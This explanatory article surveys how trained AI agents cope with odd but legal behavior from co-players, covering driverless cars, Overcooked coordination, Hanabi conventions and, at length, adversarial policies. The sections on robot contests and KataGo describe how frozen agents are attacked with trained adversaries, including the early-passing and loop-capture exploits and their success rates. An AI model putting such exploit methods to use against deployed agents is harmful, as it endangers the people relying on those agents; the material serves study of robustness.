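# How deployed AI agents should respond to bizarre but permitted behavior from people and other agents

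## What is bizarre but permitted behavior, and why does it trouble a trained agent?

An AI agent is a computer system that observes its surroundings and chooses its own actions to achieve a goal. Examples include a driverless taxi, a program that plays Go, and a language model that reads customers' emails and issues refunds. Developers train most agents by running them through a huge number of situations and adjusting them until they do well. Once deployed, an agent meets co-players, which are people or other agents whose actions affect its results, such as partners, opponents, customers or passers-by. Occasionally a co-player's behavior is bizarre but permitted, meaning that no rule forbids it and nothing in the agent's training resembled it. Co-players have brought driverless cars to a stop this way, and have beaten game-playing agents with moves that hardly look like play.

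### Permission and familiarity

Bizarre but permitted behavior is allowed by the applicable rules but unlike what the agent met in training. Whether an action is permitted is a separate question from whether it is familiar. The rules may be those of a game, the law, a service's terms, or the limits of a person's authority. Machine-learning researchers call a situation off-distribution when it does not resemble those in training.

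Whether an action is bizarre and whether it is permitted are separate questions, and Google's early driverless cars encountered all four combinations of answers. *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential* (Johnson, 2014) reports that one car came upon an elderly woman in a motorized wheelchair chasing a duck around the street with a broom. The car stopped and did not continue. Chris Urmson, who led the project, later described more such surprises in a talk covered by Business Insider's *Google's self-driving car hit a bus*, including a pedestrian who jumped and rolled over the car's hood.

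| | Like the training | Unlike the training |
|---|---|---|
| **Allowed** | A driver takes her turn at a four-way stop | A woman in a wheelchair chases a duck with a broom |
| **Not allowed** | A jaywalker crosses in the middle of the block | A pedestrian rolls over the car's hood |

Bizarre but permitted behavior is in the top right cell. Bizarre behavior that breaks the rules, in the bottom right, is easier to deal with in one respect, because the people behind the agent can call the police, claim a foul or close an account. They have no such remedy when a woman is chasing a duck, because she isn't breaking a rule.

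How familiar an act is depends more on the agent and the date than on the act itself. Urmson was listing things the car had already learned to avoid, so a second duck chase would have been less novel to it. An act can also be ordinary to people but unlike anything in an agent's training. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes an example from a kitchen game built for its experiments. People used both cooking pots, which was enough to leave an agent that had only ever practiced with itself waiting idly at one of them.

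Permission can be hard to judge on the spot. In September 2026 a man hid behind a pole and jumped into the street in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a driverless taxi. According to Carscoops' *PSA* (2026), the cab stopped, and the man ran alongside it and tried again, while a Jeep got stuck behind them. Whether he broke a traffic law depends on the street and the town, but the cab had to brake either way. With language models, the difficulty is usually about authority. A user can type a message claiming to come from the company running the service, and the model has no direct way to check. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's model Claude should behave, recommends giving such a message no more trust than any other user's words, unless it asks Claude to be more careful, which an ordinary user could ask for anyway.

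Permitted behavior does not include tampering with an agent's sensors or code. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, illustrate the difference with two examples. A pedestrian can change what a driverless car's camera records by doing something in the street, but she cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. A trader can send orders that show up in a rival's market data, but he cannot alter the record of anyone else's orders. The distinction is less clear in some cases. Children in an Osaka shopping mall surrounded a robot called Robovie II so that it could not leave, and they also covered its visual sensors, as Elektor Magazine's *Robot Gets New Routines to Escape Bullying Children* recounts. The robot can see and respond to children standing around it, but it cannot see when they cover its sensors. Locks, passwords and signed software help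 against tampering, but they do not help when an agent's sensors report the scene correctly and it still acts badly.

### Five reasons for one action

Suppose a woman steps onto a marked crossing in front of a driverless taxi, stops halfway and stays there. The taxi's cameras record the same thing whatever the explanation. She may be confused, and unsure whether a driverless car will let her pass. She may be playing, on a dare from friends at the curb. She may be probing, which means acting oddly on purpose to learn how an agent reacts, as the man with the Cybercab apparently was. She may have a good reason that the taxi cannot see, such as a child crouched behind its rear bumper. Or she may be hostile, holding the taxi in place so that an accomplice can get at the passenger.

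Two studies found mixtures of this sort. In the Osaka study, 23 children who had mistreated the robot gave usable interviews: 35 percent gave enjoyment as their reason, 22 percent curiosity, and 17 percent said that they had followed the others. Some of the children had kicked and hit the robot, so this is not a sample of permitted behavior, and children's accounts of their own motives deserve some caution. Still, more than half of the answers were enjoyment or curiosity, even among acts that look like plain aggression. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (Moore et al., 2020) reports a similar range in how adults treated a car that appeared to be driverless. The researchers gave the car fake sensors and a "Driverless Vehicle" decal, and hid its driver in a costume that looked like a car seat. In five studies over four years in three countries, they recorded ten instances of "griefing," ranging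 from playful to aggressive. The word comes from online gaming, where it means harassing other players by using the game's structure or physics in ways that its makers did not intend. The researchers chose it over "bullying" because not everyone meant to be violent or demeaning, though they add that anything that delays the car could be a problem for its passengers and makers, whatever the motive.

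Probability theory makes the agent's difficulty precise. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{reason} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{reason}) \times P(\text{reason}).$$

If a confused person, a prankster and a thief are all about equally likely to stand still on the crossing, seeing the woman stand there leaves the agent's beliefs about her reason roughly unchanged. The problem is worse when the act is unlike anything in the agent's training, because the agent has no good estimate of how likely each kind of person is to do it. Later actions may help distinguish the reasons. A prankster might laugh and walk off, while the woman with the hidden child might point at the bumper.

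More watching has its limits, however, because even complete knowledge of what a person would do in every situation does not reveal what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. In their argument, a policy is the rule a person or agent uses to choose the next action from what they have observed. "At a four-way stop, wait for whoever came first, then go" is a policy. The paper describes a person by a reward function $R$, which scores every action in every situation by how much the person wants it, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behavior and contains all of the person's skill and bias. An observer sees the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

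However, any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. To prove this, let the planner output $\pi$ no matter what the person wants. For the woman on the crossing, the paper's construction yields three explanations that fit her behavior perfectly: she wants nothing and stands there anyway, she wants exactly to stand there and acts on it, or she wants to stand there least of all and always picks her worst option.

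Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out these silly ones. If simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation, the silly explanations are among the simplest, and the sensible one is about as long as a version of it with both the goal and the planner reversed. They acknowledge that this part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language. They propose adding assumptions about people that do not come from observing behavior alone. Humans evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational. An agent can therefore still guess at motives, but the theorem means that it needs something besides the behavior itself, such as knowledge of the setting, an answer to a question, or a built-in sense of what people usually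 want.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude offers one way to act without settling the matter. Claude is meant to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, such as a question about which household chemicals combine into a dangerous gas. Most of them are probably curious or worried about safety, and a few may mean harm. Claude cannot tell them apart, so it has to choose one reply that suits them all, which makes its decisions "more like policies than individual choices."

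### Games, and what training in them teaches

An agent's training distribution is the range of situations it met in training, along with how often it met each. Google did most of its road testing in Mountain View, California, so its cars had presumably met plenty of jaywalkers but, until that one drive, no duck chases. Researchers have studied bizarre but permitted behavior most precisely in games, partly because a game's rules settle what is permitted. For game-playing agents, the training distribution often comes from self-play, in which an agent practices against or with copies of itself, as when a chess program plays millions of games against its own earlier versions. As Carroll and colleagues point out, agents trained this way for Go and the video games Dota and StarCraft met no people during training, so every human opponent differed from those they had practiced with.

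In a zero-sum game, such as rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a round, one side's gain is the other side's loss. *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (He and Cevher, 2023) writes this as $r_1(a_1, a_2) = -r_2(a_1, a_2)$ for every pair of actions, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two players' rewards. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, so $r_1 = r_2$. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs are in a common-payoff game because they both succeed if it arrives in one piece and both fail if it doesn't. Many everyday situations fall between the two. A taxi driver and a pedestrian both want to avoid a collision, but each would also like to go first.

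A best response is the policy that does best against a given policy of the co-player. Against someone who always plays rock, it is to always play paper. From this comes a measure of weakness called exploitability: how much a best-responding opponent can win beyond what perfect play would allow it. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) gives the standard formula for a two-player zero-sum game,

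$$\epsilon_1(\sigma_1) = b_2(\sigma_1) - v_2^*,$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the first player's policy, $b_2(\sigma_1)$ is what the second player earns with a best response to it, and $v_2^*$ is what the second player earns when both play perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors for a dollar, $v_2^*$ is zero. A player who always chooses rock loses a dollar every round to an opponent who has noticed, so the exploitability is 1. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, still gives something away: an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties the rest, for a profit of 25 cents a round. Only choosing each option a third of the time brings exploitability down to zero.

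This number has little to do with how strong a player looks. The half-rock player breaks even against someone who chooses at random, and could go a long time without meeting an opponent who exploits the habit. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) explain in *Approximate Exploitability* that calculating the number exactly requires going through the entire tree of possible play, which is infeasible in a large game. They instead trained a second agent to search for a best response, and it learned to exploit an agent of the AlphaZero type, the self-play design DeepMind used to master chess, shogi and Go.

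### What a mistake does in two small games

Carroll and colleagues use two small games to show why a co-player's odd move can help an agent in one setting and badly hurt it in another. In both games, the agent chooses left or right, and then the human chooses left or right.

In the zero-sum game, the human tries to minimize the agent's reward, so the agent judges each move by the worst reply the human could make. It therefore goes right, where the human's best reply, going left, would give the agent 3. But the human mistakenly goes right, and the agent gets 7.

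In the common-payoff game, the human wants the same thing as the agent, so the agent judges each move by the best payoff they could reach together. It goes left because the human could then make a move that earns them both 8. The human goes left instead of making that move, and both get 1, the worst result in the tree.

The same kind of error thus raises the agent's reward by 4 in one game and cuts it by 7 in the other, for a reason that applies beyond these two games. Let $u(a,h)$ be the agent's reward when it plays $a$ and the human replies with $h$. The zero-sum agent plans for $\max_a \min_h u(a,h)$. This assumes the worst reply, so any other reply gives the agent at least the reward it expected. The common-payoff agent plans for $\max_a \max_h u(a,h)$. This assumes the best reply, so any other reply gives the agent at most the reward it expected, and nothing in the calculation limits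 how much less it can get. This agent could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by going right, but it would have given up its chance at 8.

Carroll and colleagues use this floor on reward to explain why self-play agents have done so well against human experts, whose play the agents had never seen. The floor ought to hold against bizarre opponents too, because an opponent who does something pointless in a zero-sum game only loses reward, which the agent should gain.

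Trained agents sometimes lose to opponents that behave bizarrely within the rules. Gleave and colleagues used a simulated contest in which one humanoid robot tries to run past another to a finish line. A runner trained by self-play lost 47 percent of its contests against a normal opponent and 86 percent against one that never stood up. Opponents that moved at random or did not move at all won less than 1 percent of the time, so strangeness alone does not explain the result. The rules allowed a blocker to lie on the ground, so a runner that had learned the best policy against worst-case opponents would not have been vulnerable to this one.

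## Why do agents trained by self-play lose to opponents who play badly?

The blocker beat the runner without ever standing up because Gleave and colleagues had trained it against that one runner and rewarded it only for winning. They call the result an adversarial policy, a policy trained to make one particular agent (the victim) fail through legal actions alone, without playing well in general. Researchers have since found adversarial policies against much stronger victims, including a Go program that plays better than any human.

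### How to train an opponent against one agent

The method first freezes the victim, which keeps playing but stops learning. A new agent then plays against it repeatedly, at first more or less at random. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the new agent's actions more likely when they lead to reward.

Freezing the victim turns a two-player game into a one-player problem. Call the state of the game $s$, the adversary's action $a_\alpha$ and the victim's action $a_v$. Normally the next state depends on both actions, through a transition function $T$, and so does the adversary's reward $R_\alpha$. But a frozen victim follows a fixed policy $\pi_v$, so from the adversary's side its actions are one more random feature of the surroundings, like gusts of wind. The victim can therefore go inside the rules of a new game that has only one player:

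$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_v), \qquad R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, s') = R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_v, s'), \qquad a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s).$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. The adversary looks for the policy that earns the most total reward,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_\alpha\big(s^{(t)}, a_\alpha^{(t)}, s^{(t+1)}\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less.

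Once its strategy is frozen, the rock-paper-scissors player who favors rock is equivalent to a machine with three buttons, of which "paper" wins most often. A learner would settle on paper without needing to know who its opponent was or how to play well against anyone else.

The trained adversary approximates a best response, so its winnings give a minimum for the victim's exploitability; training may have missed a better attack. In the robot experiments, the adversary only had to play the victim many times, without access to its inner workings. Freezing the victim is also realistic. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems commonly validate a model and then stop changing it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults.

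### Robots that fall over untouched

The victims in the 2019 study were simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent as many, in about eight hours on four processor cores.

In the running contest, the adversary lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without the adversary touching it. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the adversary from the runner by fixing the runner's reading of its opponent's position, as though the opponent were still standing at the start. The runner, which had lost 86 percent of its contests with this adversary, then won 99 percent.

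Hiding the opponent from the runner had the opposite effect against a normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47 to 78 percent. So the runner made good use of what it saw in ordinary contests, but seeing an opponent lying down made it fall. An ideal reasoner would never do worse for having more information, since it could ignore whatever didn't help.

The researchers also tried a sumo contest, in which a robot loses as soon as it falls, so the adversary could not win by lying down. It learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead, and one victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88 percent of contests. Kneeling worked less well against two other victims, trained in the same way from different random starting points. They lost only 62 and 45 percent of contests, which was less than they lost to the best normal opponents.

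Adversaries did much worse when the wrestlers had four-legged "Ant" bodies than when they had humanoid ones. Gleave and colleagues expected this because the victim sees an Ant's joint positions as 15 numbers and a humanoid's as 24, so the adversary has fewer numbers to manipulate. This is only one comparison, though, and the two bodies differ in other ways, such as how easily they fall over.

### Random oddity and optimized oddity

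Gleave and colleagues concluded that most of their victims could cope with strange observations, as long as nobody had optimized those observations to defeat them. Opponents that moved randomly or stayed still almost never beat the runner and did no better in sumo. The exception was a soccer penalty shootout, where the same two opponents won between 30 and 50 percent of the time as goalkeepers. Some of those wins may be ordinary missed kicks, since the goalkeeper wins whenever the ball stays out of the goal, but that is a high rate for an opponent that does nothing.

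They then recorded the activity of the victim's neural network at every step of a contest, as a list of 128 numbers, and fitted a statistical model to the lists from games against a normal opponent. They used the model to estimate how probable the activity was in games against other opponents. Adversaries caused the least probable activity, but random opponents caused activity that was only slightly more probable, and the victims beat random opponents almost every time in two of the three humanoid games. Unusual activity in the network therefore cannot be enough to make an agent fail. The model was also a crude gauge of danger because, in sumo, two normal opponents that it had not been fitted to caused activity as improbable as the random opponent did.

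Suppose one strange behavior in 100,000 makes an agent fail. A passerby who does one strange thing has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure. An adversary that can try a million behaviors should find about ten that work, and it can then repeat the best one. Most people who act oddly around a deployed agent are not searching for ways to make it fail. The ones who might be are those who can try repeatedly and keep what works.

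An obvious remedy is to give the victim more practice against the adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate in the running contest from 87 percent to around 10 percent. However, a runner that practiced only against the adversary no longer played well against a normal blocker. A runner that practiced against both did better, though it lost 57 percent of its contests with the normal blocker, up from 48 percent. Gleave and colleagues then froze the improved runners and trained new adversaries against them. These won at least as often as the first had, but by lying where the runner would trip over them. The researchers considered this partial progress because the runners no longer fell over merely from seeing a body on the ground.

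### Two tricks that beat a superhuman Go program

The robots were not especially skilled, so stronger agents might not have such weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

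KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Each step of the search is called a visit. KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player with no search, and is much stronger than any human with 4,096 visits per move.

Wang and colleagues' adversary also used search, but it took KataGo's moves in that search from KataGo's own network instead of guessing them. The attackers therefore needed a copy of KataGo that they could run, though they did not need to see its weights. The adversary first played old, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

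The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured one corner of the board and left a few stray stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. Human players would agree that the strays were doomed and remove them before counting. KataGo was using rules that suit computers because they don't require this agreement. Under these rules, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones, so KataGo needed to capture the strays before the game ended. Instead it passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with most of KataGo's territory counting for nothing.

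This adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent after its final move, but KataGo won only 1.2 percent of the games. On average, the network predicted a win by about 135 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by about 86. Training the adversary took 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

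Wang and colleagues rejected the explanation that KataGo was only playing as a polite human would and lost on a technicality. They had switched off its optional settings for human-style play, and they used the rules that were most common in its training. Still, a little search mostly removed the weakness, and when a hand-written patch stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost every game.

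The researchers then attacked the patched KataGo with a second adversary, which found a weakness that was harder to fix. The adversary first places a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds the group with a chain of stones that forms a closed loop. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary slowly surrounds the loop from the outside. KataGo could save its stones with a simple move that someone who had played for only a few months might find. Instead it plays elsewhere, the adversary fills in the last empty points next to the loop, and KataGo loses the whole chain. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

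More search made this trick less reliable but did not stop it. These are the results against the unpatched KataGo:

| KataGo's search per move | Games played | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows rest on few games because 10 million visits can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The researchers also picked five positions in which KataGo had made its decisive mistake with a million visits and gave it a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

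The loop trick took more computing to find than the passing trick. Training the adversary took 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo, although an earlier version that had used 7.6 percent was already winning 94 percent of its games against the patched program with 4,096 visits. A casual prankster couldn't do that much computing, but once the trick had been found, others could use it without repeating the training.

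Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are high given that even the best humans almost never beat either program, and that the adversary chose its moves as if it were playing KataGo. People could use the trick more flexibly. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then played without any computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked program on a public Go server. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start, a lead that would make a human professional practically certain to win. Other players have since used the trick against several more programs.

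The adversary was poor at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it. The team then put it on the public server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It was at some disadvantage because it chose its moves as if each human opponent were KataGo, though the researchers doubt that a better model of people would have helped much. The sample games on *Adversarial policies in Go*, a site run by FAR AI, the research organization behind much of this work, show how heavily the adversary relied on one trick. It won many of them by more than 100 points, but when the trick failed it lost by 127 points or more.

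Wang and colleagues also tested whether simple odd play was enough to beat KataGo, using opponents that followed fixed recipes. One played random legal moves, and another played random moves as close to the edge of the board as it could. The edge player won 45 percent of its games as White against KataGo without search, helped by the bonus points White gets for moving second. No recipe worked well once KataGo searched even four visits per move. But a version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through its training, playing without search, lost every game to both the random player and the edge player. The patch against early passing ended those losses, so the random players had apparently won through the same weakness as the first adversary. Random play can therefore beat a strong agent if the agent's weakness is broad enough for an opponent to hit it by accident.

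These results describe particular programs at a particular time. KataGo's developers have since trained it on loop positions, but Scientific American reported that a new adversary beat an updated version 91 percent of the time.

### Why self-play leaves gaps

In theory, self-play should not leave such gaps. Idealized versions provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero, so no opponent could beat it on average. Real training never reaches this ideal in a game as large as Go, where nobody can compute perfect play, so every practical Go program must have some weakness. People were surprised that KataGo's weakness was so bad and that a beginner could have avoided it.

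One explanation is that an agent can learn to beat its latest copy without getting better overall. This can happen in games that aren't transitive, meaning that players can't be ranked so that higher-ranked players beat lower-ranked ones. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that plays rock could learn to play paper to beat its copy, then scissors to beat paper. After a third round of training it would be playing rock again, even though each version beat the one before it.

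Wang and colleagues found a cycle in Go: their adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the adversary. They treat a cycle like this as the sign of a real exploit, because an opponent that beat KataGo by playing better Go would also beat the amateurs. Go otherwise looks transitive, since professionals reliably beat amateurs. Wang and colleagues also note an earlier argument that real games become more transitive as players get stronger, which would mean, contrary to their results, that cycles pose little threat to self-play at KataGo's level.

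Another explanation concerns situations that self-play never reaches. A network learns from the positions that come up in its training games. If $d(s)$ is how often position $s$ comes up and $\ell(s)$ is how wrong the network is there, then training reduces roughly

$$L = \sum_s d(s)\,\ell(s).$$

Where $d(s)$ is close to zero, even large errors by the network barely increase $L$. Both players in self-play have the same habits, so if neither steers toward a certain kind of position, training doesn't correct the network's errors there. An opponent with different habits can steer the game to such a position. Skill may make this worse. Strong players don't leave stray stones around a lost corner or spend a hundred moves encircling a group that is easy to save, so a strong program rarely has to respond to such play.

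There is some evidence for this account. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs like it have trouble judging groups that form a loop, which are normally very rare. Wang and colleagues tested the idea by changing one or two stones to break the loop while keeping the score, the best moves and the safety of every group practically the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently, so the loop itself seems to mislead the network. Inside the network, the difference was concentrated in a few components of one late layer.

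Wang and colleagues only conjecture that KataGo fell for the passing trick because the positions were so unlike its self-play games. They did show that a neural network can learn to judge these positions, since the adversary's own network predicted the results accurately. Rarity alone doesn't fully explain the mistake either, because games against random opponents are full of positions that self-play never produces, and KataGo handles those well with a little search. Its network judges most unfamiliar positions well enough, but nobody has a general way to tell in advance which ones it will misjudge. The question was still open in March 2026, when Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) covered new research on such blind spots.

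The Go study also suggests that habits can matter as much as judgment. As the adversary got better at beating strong versions of KataGo, it got worse at beating a very early, weak one. The team's Go expert reviewed the games and found no sign that the weak version recognized the danger. When it was far ahead, it made many defensive moves, including unnecessary ones, as human beginners often do, and some of those moves happened to save its stones.

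### A self-play agent on a public ladder

More recent evidence comes from Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players grow armies on a mostly hidden grid and try to capture each other's general. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that learned the game from scratch by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. The agent then joined the public ranking ladder, where anyone could play against it, and became the top-rated player.

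The agent's rated games were close to a natural test for exploits, because the same version ran for two months, from April to June 2026, and anyone who found a trick could have kept using it. The agent played 1,147 games against 173 accounts and won more than 80 percent of them. Nobody who played it ten or more times in that period came out ahead, and the best record among them was 9 wins in 21 games. One of the top human players won 65 of 249 games against it.

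Straka (2026), in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, recalls that self-play always led an earlier agent for the same game to one very aggressive style. The agent reached the top 100, but players who knew how to defend and build a lasting advantage could beat it. Those players won by playing well, so this was an ordinary weakness of style rather than a case of losing to bad play. Straka also warns that an agent that trains only against its latest copy can overfit to that opponent and go around in cycles.

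The newer agent had dropped from first place to second by the time Straka wrote his account. In September, *Generals bot competition* (Arnold, 2026) mentioned that another competitor's bot was ranked first in the world. A player has to beat a wide range of opponents to top a ladder, so that bot is probably stronger overall, not a specialist in beating one agent.

The ladder record is good evidence that the agent has no easy weakness that a strong player would notice within a few hundred games, but much weaker evidence that it has no serious weakness at all. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either trick before the adversaries found them. The adversaries needed about 92,000 games for the passing trick and about a million for the loop, far more than any human could play. Straka and colleagues report no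 comparable search for an adversary against their agent, though one would be fairly easy to run because their simulator is public and can play tens of millions of turns per second on a single graphics processor.

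## What goes wrong when a human partner acts unexpectedly?

The adversaries that beat KataGo needed many thousands of training games to find a behavior that made it fail, but in a cooperative game, a partner can make an agent fail by accident. Carroll and colleagues used two small games to show how much a partner's mistake can hurt a cooperative agent, and tested the idea more fully in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen and receive the same reward.

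### Cooking with a partner who has other plans

The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, which earns 20 points. A round lasts 400 steps. The researchers built five kitchens with different difficulties:

- In Cramped Room, the cooks easily bump into each other.
- In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for a different job.
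- In Coordination Ring, the cooks have to get around a narrow loop without blocking each other.
- In Forced Coordination, neither cook can finish a soup alone.
- In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the counter is faster than carrying them around it.

Carroll and colleagues trained three main kinds of agent for each kitchen. One learned by self-play, and another by population-based training, in which three agents practiced with one another and the program periodically replaced the weakest with an altered copy of the strongest. The third practiced with a neural network trained to copy what people did in recorded games. The researchers trained this network on half of the about 16 recordings for each kitchen, and used the other half to train a second network that served as the simulated human in the tests.

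The self-play and population agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the simulated human. They struggled to match even a network that only imitated people. The agent that had practiced with a human model did better than both.

The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model earned more than the other two in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the remaining two. The pattern was the same as in the simulation, but weaker. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people made up some of the difference by adapting. In Cramped Room, for instance, the self-play agent always carried soup to the right and then down, even when a person was standing in the corner along that route. People noticed and stood somewhere else, which the simulated human could not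 learn to do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared the play of learned human models like this one with the original human games and found that the models covered only part of what people did.

Some participants hardly tried to cook. They knew they were playing with an AI, and they watched it or got in its way, apparently to find out where it would fail. Carroll and colleagues excluded these rounds and those with faulty recordings, 41 in all, from their main analysis. With the uncooperative rounds included, the human-trained agent's advantage over the self-play agent fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Removing them was reasonable in a study of cooperation, but people will also probe deployed agents, and those agents will still have to act.

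### How both cooks get stuck

Suppose a person is standing near the dishes and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. Because of the kitchen's layout, the fastest plan is for the person to turn around and fetch the onion while the agent delivers the soup. The person reaches for a dish instead, as most people would. An agent that expects its partner to make the best move still counts on the person to fetch the onion, so it goes to get a dish too, and both are delivering the same soup while nobody fills the pot.

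As in the small common-payoff game, the agent carries out its half of the best joint plan whether or not the person does the other half. Replanning after every step does not solve this. Carroll and colleagues tested a planner that did so, and its reward with the simulated human still dropped sharply because each new plan still assumed an ideal partner. Much of the loss seemed to come from the simulated human moving more slowly than the planner predicted.

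The same expectation can produce a standoff. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population agents usually expected traffic to go one way around for a given part of the job. When a person came the other way, the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave way. The agent trained with the human model was more flexible. It kept to the shorter path when carrying a dish to collect a soup, but tended to follow the person's route when carrying onions.

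A planner's model of its human partner helps only to the extent that it is accurate. The researchers gave one planner the human model based on the first half of the recordings and paired it with the simulated human based on the second half. The pair often fell into a loop that lasted for the rest of the round and earned little or nothing. Both chose their actions without any randomness, so neither broke the loop.

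### Unfamiliar positions and clashing habits

Practicing with a human model could help simply because the model is erratic and so leads the agent into more varied positions. Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation but thought it unlikely. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested it in *OvercookedV2*, using agents instead of people. They trained ten self-play agents separately, then paired them with one another to test zero-shot coordination, which means working with a partner one has never trained or played with.

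They also trained ten agents from varied starting positions. They let the agents play together, saved every tenth position, and had each agent practice with itself from positions drawn at random from that collection. They repeated this ten times during training. No agent trained with another, so the agents could not develop shared habits. The table gives average rewards in the same five kitchens.

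| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with itself | Ordinary self-play: with a stranger | Varied starts: with itself | Varied starts: with a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the trouble in these kitchens comes from unfamiliar positions rather than incompatible ways of working. The evidence is strongest for Forced Coordination, where the loss from working with a stranger fell from 61 points to 8. It is weaker for Coordination Ring, where a loss of 71 points remained. That kitchen has two equally good strategies, so some of the agents paired there may have had opposite habits.

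The first two rows may make the agents look more robust than they are, because the strangers were trained with the same method. Gessler and colleagues also played with the agents that Carroll's team had released. In Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, a person could disrupt the agents just by leaving dishes on several counters. The agents could still do every step of making soup, but they stood in a corner or kept putting down and picking up the same onion.

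Practice from more starting positions helps much less when the partners have to communicate. Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens in which only one cook can see which recipe to make. In one, that cook can press a button to show the other the recipe, but pressing it loses points. Self-play agents avoided the penalty by inventing signals, such as leaving an ingredient on the middle counter. They averaged 154 points with themselves and −55 with strangers, and training from varied starting positions raised the score with strangers only to −17. Some pairs stopped moving, and others repeatedly delivered the wrong dish.

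### When a hint means something else

Leaving an ingredient on a counter to signal a recipe is a convention, a shared habit that gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. Researchers have studied conventions most closely in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players build five stacks of cards, one for each color, in order from 1 to 5. Each player can see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. A hint names a color or a number and identifies every card of that kind in the partner's hand. The players lose one of three lives when someone plays a card that doesn't fit. A perfect score is 25. If the players lose all three lives, the game ends, and AI researchers usually score it as zero.

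In the card game Hanabi, the rules fix only the literal meaning of a hint. Two copies of an agent that learn together can give a hint any additional meaning, as long as both learn it. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to tell their partner that the newest card was playable, a convention no person would guess.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured how well agents with different habits of this kind play together. They trained 12 agents by the same self-play method, with small differences in network design and random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves and 2.52 when paired with one another. In one pairing, an agent hinted a certain color to mean "discard your first card," and its partner took the hint as "play your second card."

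A person may give a hint that follows no convention, perhaps only to share a fact or perhaps at random. The agent still interprets the hint by its own private code and plays a card. Because the hint is legal and has a meaning in that code, the agent has no sign of a misunderstanding until the card fails, and three failed cards end the game.

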